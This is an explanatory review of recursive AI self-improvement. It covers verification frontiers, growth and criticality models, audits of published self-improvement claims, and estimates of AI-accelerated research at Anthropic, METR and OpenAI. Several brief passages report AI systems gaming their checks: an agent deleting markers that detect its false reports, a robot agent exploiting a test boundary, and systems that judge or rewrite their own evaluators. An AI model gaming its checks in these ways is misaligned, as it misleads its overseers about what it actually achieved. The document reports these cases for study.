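A system can solve more benchmark tasks because it searches better or because it is allowed to do something new. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) defines two sets of tasks to separate these cases. A system's native reach contains the tasks for which some solution would pass the filter under its default permissions. Its closure frontier contains the tasks for which some solution would pass under any permissions the system may use. Both definitions require only that an acceptable solution exists, however unlikely the system is to find it.

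Lu demonstrates the difference with a simple program-repair agent that uses no neural network. Each program combines eight yes-or-no inputs through seven gates arranged in a tree, with four gates at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. Every gate starts as AND, and the agent may change certain gates to OR or XOR. A verifier compares the program with the target on all 256 possible inputs. There are three ways to improve the agent:

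- **Better search.** With permission to edit the four bottom gates, the agent can match 81 targets. Trying programs blindly takes 41 verifier calls on average. If the verifier returns an input on which the program fails, the agent can skip other programs that fail on it, which cuts the average to 5.6 calls. The agent can still match the same 81 targets.
- **Broader default permissions.** Suppose that the agent may edit only one gate by default, but may use permission to edit all four bottom gates. Making the broader permission the default raises its native reach from 3 targets to 81, while its frontier stays at 81.
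- **A wider frontier.** Permission to edit all seven gates raises the frontier to 2,187 targets. Blind search then averages 1,094 verifier calls, compared with 10.4 for search with feedback.

One of the new targets is 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. The agent cannot match it while the top gate is AND, however well it searches, because the program then outputs 1 only when both halves of the tree output 1. The target is 1 when the first four inputs are 1 and the last four are 0, so the second half must output 1 on four zeros. By symmetry, the first half must too. The program would then output 1 when all eight inputs are 0, but the target is 0 in that case.

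A system can improve greatly even if its frontier doesn't change. If a theorem prover uses a fixed version of Lean and a fixed limit on proof length, its frontier already contains every theorem with a proof that fits within the limit. Training cannot add to that set, but it can reduce the number of attempts needed to find a proof from billions to ten. Conversely, a wider frontier may lower the agent's success rate within a fixed budget, because the agent has more programs to search.

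Lu also shows how a filter's errors add up when it selects new versions of a system. If each decision has at most a probability δ of accepting a change that is not an improvement, regardless of earlier decisions, the probability of at least one such error in M decisions is at most Mδ. Keeping this bound below 5% over 100 decisions requires an error rate below 0.05% per decision. Rejected changes also count towards M, because the filter could have made an error on each decision.

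Repeated voting can provide that reliability if the votes are independent and each accepts a bad candidate at most a third of the time. By Lu's formula, taking the majority of 137 votes is then enough for 100 decisions. The MATH-500 judges that Iyengar measured meet neither condition, because they accepted about half of the wrong answers and shared many of their errors. Testing every new version on the same benchmark creates a similar problem, since later candidates can adapt to its particular tasks.

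### Growth when outputs return as inputs

*When Your Own Output Becomes Your Training Data* (Ando, 2025) presents a model called Noise-to-Meaning Recursive Self-Improvement, in which a generator reads its context, uses some randomness to produce an output, and adds the output to the context for the next round. The paper concludes that a system's "internal complexity" grows without bound once it passes a threshold. Despite the paper's title, the model does not require any training.

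Let C_t be the size of the context after t rounds, and let Ω_t measure the information in the next output. The proof assumes that

C_{t+1} ≥ C_t + δ × Ω_t,

where δ is a positive constant, and that Ω_t is greater than a threshold Γ whenever the context is larger than Γ. Once the context passes the threshold, each round therefore adds at least δΓ. After k more rounds it has grown by at least kδΓ, which has no upper limit. With δ = 1 and Γ = 20, for instance, 100 rounds add at least 2,000 units.

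The conclusion follows easily because the assumptions guarantee a minimum amount of growth in every round. This growth is in the size of the context, which may be unrelated to its quality. One of Ando's suggested measures of information is the number of bits that compression removes from a text. By that measure, a sentence repeated 1,000 times can score higher than a concise proof of the same length. The loop has no filter, so it never checks whether an output is correct or useful.

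Ando tested the formal model by having Llama-3-8B read its own output over ten rounds. With random sampling, the context grew by about 22 tokens per round and reached 218. When Llama-3-8B always chose the most likely token, the context settled at nine tokens after two rounds. The test measured the length of the context but not whether Llama-3-8B got better at anything.

Real models also have a limit on how much text they can read at once. Ando proves that such a limit keeps the context bounded. The context fills up, loses its oldest text and fills up again.

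### Gain, closure, difficulty and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models a whole research process, including its human researchers, and asks whether a small improvement leads to larger ones later. Four quantities determine the answer:

- Gain, a, is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of further AI research.
- Closure, χ, is the fraction of that gain that survives testing, review and integration into the next system.
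- Hardening, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult.
- Delay, τ, is the time before an improvement starts to help with further research.

Let x be the AI's research capability. In the model, progress at time t has the speed

r × f(x) × e^Φ,

where r is the baseline rate of research, f(x) falls as the remaining problems get harder, and Φ is the boost from the AI that existed τ years earlier. A small extra gain ξ in capability later raises productivity by a proportion of about χaξ. It also lowers productivity by about σξ, because the next improvement is harder to find. The balance depends on the ratio

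R = χa / σ,

which works like the reproduction number of an epidemic. If R is above 1, a small gain leads to larger gains, and if it is below 1, the effect dies away. With a = 3, χ = 0.5 and σ = 2, for example, R is 0.75. Raising closure to 0.8 makes it 1.2, even if the AI itself is no more capable.

The baseline rate r does not appear in the ratio because it multiplies both effects equally. More computing power or more researchers can therefore speed up progress without making it self-amplifying. R can also pass 1 before anyone notices a change in pace, because amplification is very slow at first.

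Because of the delay τ, a small gain cannot grow faster than the rate (ln R)/τ, however large r is. With R = 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain takes at least about ten months to double. Faster growth would require a shorter development cycle or a higher R.

Burtsev simulated different values of a, assuming that capability has a fixed upper limit. Closure starts at 0.5 and rises with capability, and progress gets harder as the system approaches the limit. The last two columns show the time needed to get 50% and 80% of the way to the limit. Burtsev uses these two levels as stand-ins for artificial general intelligence and superintelligence.

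| Gain a | Highest R | Years to 50% | Years to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Even with a gain of 0.5, which is far too weak for self-amplification, the system reaches 80% about 22 years sooner. With a gain of 3, R rises from 0.75 to 1.06, then drops below 1 again before the halfway point. The brief period above 1 leaves the system permanently ahead of where it would have been. No direct measurements of gain, closure or hardening were available to set the values, so these times are not forecasts.

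Amplification always ends in these simulations because the model assumes that progress becomes extremely hard near a limit. A scientific breakthrough could move that limit and start another period of amplification. Several laboratories can also pass the threshold together even if none does so alone. If two laboratories each have an internal R of 0.7, and each gets another 0.4 from the other's advances, their combined R is 1.1.

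A single number for closure or delay may be too simple for a real laboratory. *No Second Run* (2026) explains that the usual cycle of proposing a change, running it, measuring the result and updating the system cannot work on a full frontier pre-training run, which takes months and cannot be repeated. The researchers instead use smaller loops, such as debugging the data or the computing infrastructure. Each loop has its own delay, and an improvement in one may contribute little to the next model.

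### Fitting the models to working loops

The models describe different parts of the loop and measure different things.

| Model | Generator | Filter | Update | What the main result concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | The current program | An exact score | Replace the program | Steps to the best program |
| Schmidhuber | Proof search | A proof of higher utility | Rewrite any of the software | Expected utility |
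| Moser and colleagues | Any program that proposes versions | Any program that always halts | Replace the current version | True and measured scores |
| Lu | Any search method | A verifier with fixed limits | Change the search, permissions or verifier | Which tasks have an acceptable solution |
| Ando | A model that reads its own output | None | Add the output to the context | Size of the context |
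| Burtsev | AI systems and researchers | Testing and review, as part of closure | Build the next system after a delay | Whether small gains grow |

The impossibility theorem becomes relevant when a filter has to decide whether a new prover is better on every possible theorem. It does not apply to checking a single proof in Lean, which is a finite task with a definite answer. Developers avoid judging provers on every theorem by comparing them on a fixed benchmark with a limited number of attempts. This comparison is reliable for the benchmark, but it can miss drift on other theorems.

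In loops that train on code, the measured score comes from tests and their time limits, and the true score is correct behaviour on every input. When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for too long, its pass@1 rose slightly while its pass@256 fell, which is close to what happens in the ten-task example. A filter that compared only single attempts would have accepted the later version. Allowing more attempts revealed the loss, as a longer timeout would in the example.

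These loops have no exact counterpart to the self-referential candidate, because a language model does not run the whole filter inside its answer. But repeated acceptance and rejection can train a model to produce what the filter rewards. Cheating also does not require a logical paradox. The agent that deleted the markers used to detect its false reports exploited a flaw in the evaluator.

Ando's assumptions fit current systems poorly. h1 and Eureka both put earlier work back into the context, but their context is limited and they use Lean to check the results. Burtsev's model suits whole laboratories better than individual loops. For example, AlphaEvolve shortened Gemini's training time, which raises the baseline rate r but is not in itself evidence of recursive gain.

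Most of the apparent contradictions come from treating different quantities as the same. A context can grow forever while the system's true score falls. A Gödel machine can miss infinitely many improvements even if every change it makes is optimal, because each change is compared only with what the machine might otherwise go on to do. Research can also speed itself up while Lu's frontier stays fixed, if each generation of AI finds acceptable solutions faster.

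Whether AI research is now above or below Burtsev's threshold can only be settled with data, not with these theorems. Measured speed-ups in research would help to estimate the gain, but closure and hardening need separate measurements.

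## Audits of claims that AI systems improve their own improvement

A loop can produce a much better program or model while its improver stays the same. Researchers have to test the improver separately to find out whether it has also got better, because the size of the gains in each round is a poor guide. Gains tend to shrink as a system nears the top of a benchmark, even if the improver is getting better. They can also grow when a fixed improver reaches a system with more room for improvement.

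### The swap test

In a swap test, researchers apply an earlier and a later improver to the same starting system with the same budget, then compare the results on unseen tasks. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) gives an example of why the starting system matters. Systems A and B both score zero, but any improver adds 0.1 to A's score and 0.8 to B's. If the earlier improver worked on A and the later one on B, the later one would look better by 0.7, although the two are equally good. Comparing the starting scores would not reveal the problem, so the starting systems have to be identical.

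Many developers run the whole loop twice, once with an improver that can change and once with a frozen one, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments. This tests whether changing the improver leads to better results over a full run. But the two runs soon produce different systems, so the comparison doesn't show whether a later improver would beat an earlier one if both started from the same system.

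The final tasks have to be new because selection alone raises scores. Suppose a loop tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. If the scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, Chen, Zhu and Zheng's formulas give an average of 4.2 accepted changes and an apparent gain of about 5 points. The expected gain on new tasks is zero.

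### A census of published claims

Chen, Zhu and Zheng then measured how often researchers run such tests. They searched the preprint server arXiv for titles and abstracts containing "recursive self-improvement" or a close variant and found 173 papers posted by 17 October 2026. Of these, 114 described a working loop, tested it and claimed an improvement. In 90 of the 114, the researchers called their own system recursive self-improvement.

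A language model read each paper in full and proposed codes for its claims and tests, with supporting passages. A person who had not seen those codes then coded a random sample of 30 papers. The model and the person disagreed on 177 of 900 codes, and a third reader, who did not know which codes were the person's, sided with the person in 174 cases. Chen, Zhu and Zheng corrected the sample and revised their rules, but nobody checked most of the remaining codes individually.

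| What the papers contain | All 90 papers | The 22 of them in the human-checked sample |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation on tasks unused for any selection | 60% | 45% |
| Two or more full runs of the loop, each evaluated outside it | 22% | 14% |
| A stated scope wider than the experiments | 30% | 55% |

The language model's judgments were probably too generous, so the figures for all 90 papers may make the evidence look stronger than it is. In both columns, though, repeated runs are much rarer than evaluation on unused tasks. Cost is one likely reason, since each run may involve training models or thousands of agent attempts. In 73% of the 90 papers, the researchers reported a single run or did not give the number of runs. They compared the loop with another method, such as drawing more samples from the original system, on a matched budget in only 37% of the papers.

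The census counts a test as absent if the researchers did not report it, so a low figure does not mean the loops failed. It also misses similar systems whose developers use another name. As a check, Chen, Zhu and Zheng coded 20 established works on self-improvement, most from outside their search. They again found evaluation beyond the development tasks in 95% of the works and repeated runs in only 25%.

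### How improvers did in swap tests

In 26 of the 90 papers, the researchers claimed to have made the improver better. An independent coder classified the comparisons they used to support this claim. Chen, Zhu and Zheng then applied a stricter rule about identical starts.

| Comparison | Papers |
|---|---|
| Earlier and later improvers from an identical start, with a matched budget | 4 |
| The same, but without a stated matched budget | 3 |
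| A changing improver against a frozen one over a full run | 7 |
| Another comparison, such as a changing evaluator against a frozen one | 9 |
| None | 3 |

The later improver beat the earlier one in three of the four matched tests that swapped one for the other. MetaRSI's updated improver added 7.2 points to a released system, compared with 4.9 for the original improver. In Sivia, a learned procedure for updating an agent's skills beat the initial one. In Lee and colleagues' multi-agent loop, the trained model's plans also won, although one of the two outside judges had generated the training tasks.

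In STOP, a 2024 system, a language model rewrites a program for improving code. The rewritten improver helped when it ran on GPT-4 but not on GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. AIDE²'s developers tested their discovered agent and a human-engineered one as improvers. The final scores were 0.780 and 0.782, and the developers called the result inconclusive.

These tests show that an AI system can sometimes produce a better improver. To show that the gains compound, researchers would need a series of swap tests in which each new improver's advantage is larger than the previous one's.

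Requiring identical starting points excludes some well-known results. Hyperagents moved an evolved improver to new tasks together with the agent that performs the tasks, so a better result could have come from either.

### Gains that shrink outside the loop

In 24 of the 114 papers, researchers reported gains inside the loop that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an outside test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng describe a robotics loop that ran for 123 rounds. The loop accepted a skill only after it passed several tests, including trials on new scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never completed its target task. The test for reaching an object used a spherical boundary, and the agent learned to stop exactly on it. People also had to repair the surrounding software about twice for every skill the loop accepted.

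Other gains shrink under further testing but do not disappear. The Mendel Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, raised accuracy on its 60 search tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%. The resulting agent gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two held-out benchmarks, a useful improvement but much smaller than the 42.4-point gain on the search tasks. Athanor's developers re-evaluated 23 of that system's best candidates. For 19 of them, the first score was higher than the average of the later ones, as expected when selection favours lucky results.

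New tasks offer less protection if the final grader makes the same mistakes as the filter. In one self-play experiment, the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while true accuracy stayed at 20%. Judges from other model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. The Red Queen Gödel Machine, which changes its own evaluators, raises a similar concern because its evolved proof-writer beat a human-engineered baseline only when the scoring panel included the system's own grader. Without that grader, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08.

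The 24 papers do not give a failure rate. In 64 of the 90 papers that use the term for their own system, the researchers did not report scores from inside and outside the loop in a way that would show a difference between them.

### Do stronger filters produce larger gains?

A July 2026 survey of 1,250 papers by a different group, Chen and colleagues, links stronger filters to larger gains, but this is a qualitative pattern, not a measured correlation. They sorted the papers mainly by applying keyword rules to titles and abstracts.

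It is plausible that systems improve more on tasks with strong filters, but part of this pattern may come from how researchers measure gains. On those tasks they can reliably show that a system improved, whereas a real gain in essay writing is hard to demonstrate. Experiments that change only the filter are therefore better evidence, and in several of them stronger checks did lead to better results.

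The survey also covers a very young literature, with about 74% of the papers appearing in 2026. One person handled the classification and corrections, and roughly one in seven of the papers added in a second search was only loosely related to the subject. Chen and colleagues found little work on measuring self-improvement well enough to guide regulation. Some of the most direct evidence comes from AI companies, which have their own reasons to publish or withhold it.

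### Claude's share of Anthropic's code

Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase by May 2026. Engineers still direct and review that work. The figure doesn't measure how valuable the code was or how long people would have taken to write it. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic's figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

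Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* also reports that each of the company's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated what eight times as much code might mean for research. In the simplest version of the model, researchers used to spend a fraction β of their time coding, AI multiplies their code output by M, and their other work gets no faster. Their overall output then grows by a factor of

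M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the labour factor is about 2.8. It falls to about 2.1 if AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same function, which is Kwa's rough estimate from an earlier trial. Research also needs computing power for experiments, so one formula that Kwa cites raises the labour factor to the power 0.55, which turns 2.8 into an overall speed-up of about 1.8.

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions, and researchers' own estimates of how much AI helps them are not a reliable alternative. In a randomised METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then. According to Kwa, METR later could not run a new trial because developers were too reluctant to work without AI.

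### METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has also tried to measure the pace of progress directly. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks between August and October 2026, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free access to its models and had the right to redact non-public information.

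Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results of a study that used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The study compared growth in that score since October 2025 with growth between March 2024 and October 2025.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
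| Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, with other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers confidently rule out a quicker rise in training compute as the cause. They are less sure about late 2025, when other factors probably played a larger part. The estimate applies mainly to tasks with clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work may differ.

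Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) objects that the public received a verdict without the evidence. The published index results alone are compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to a near tripling.

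The exact figure matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a doubling of progress that is plausibly due to AI. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. According to Brinsa, the private version of that report gave a central estimate just below a twofold speedup and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

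Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that Anthropic has now crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so Cotra estimates that they would have to improve two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally, labour would have to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra's final guess is a labour speed-up of about ten times, because new ideas also get harder to find. The formula Kwa cites would require labour to speed up only 3.5 times to double research speed, so the same observed pace can imply very different amounts of help from AI.

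### OpenAI's self-improvement rating

OpenAI publishes a rating of each model's self-improvement capability, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes a set of evaluations for deciding whether a model rates "High". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that Astra reached that level but its companion model, Sol, did not.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers the company's OpenAI Epoch Capabilities Index separately from its self-improvement rating. A capability score or rating can show that a model can help with research, but not how much faster OpenAI's research has become. OpenAI also assigns the self-improvement rating itself, so the rating is not an independent audit.

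### Disagreement over the term

Researchers disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. On a strict view, a system has to improve its own improver, which a swap test can check directly. Chen and colleagues reserve the term for open-ended systems that also change the criteria for improvement. In the census, 14 of the 90 systems changed their own evaluator, grading criteria or tests. Some developers are careful about the label. Frontis-MA1's developers, for example, describe their system as a step that does not yet achieve recursive self-improvement.

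Others look at the whole research process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, treats METR's result as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away. This broader use of the term has a precedent in Good's original feedback loop, which can include people and their equipment. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, although Anthropic redacted its analysis of bottlenecks. But a doubled pace does not prove that there is a self-amplifying loop. In Burtsev's model, for instance, AI can speed up research considerably while each gain still leads to a smaller one.

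None of the company figures isolates the effect of generate-and-filter training. Claude's share of the code includes code written for every purpose, and METR's estimate covers everything that made Anthropic's models better, from new algorithms to faster engineering. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three of four measures of AI progress, apparently because of reasoning models. Developers train many of those models by rewarding answers that pass a check, so this training could have sped up progress even if people had done all the research.

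To separate the two effects, a company would need to train the same model with and without the filtered outputs, and run a swap test in which comparable research teams work with an older and a newer model.
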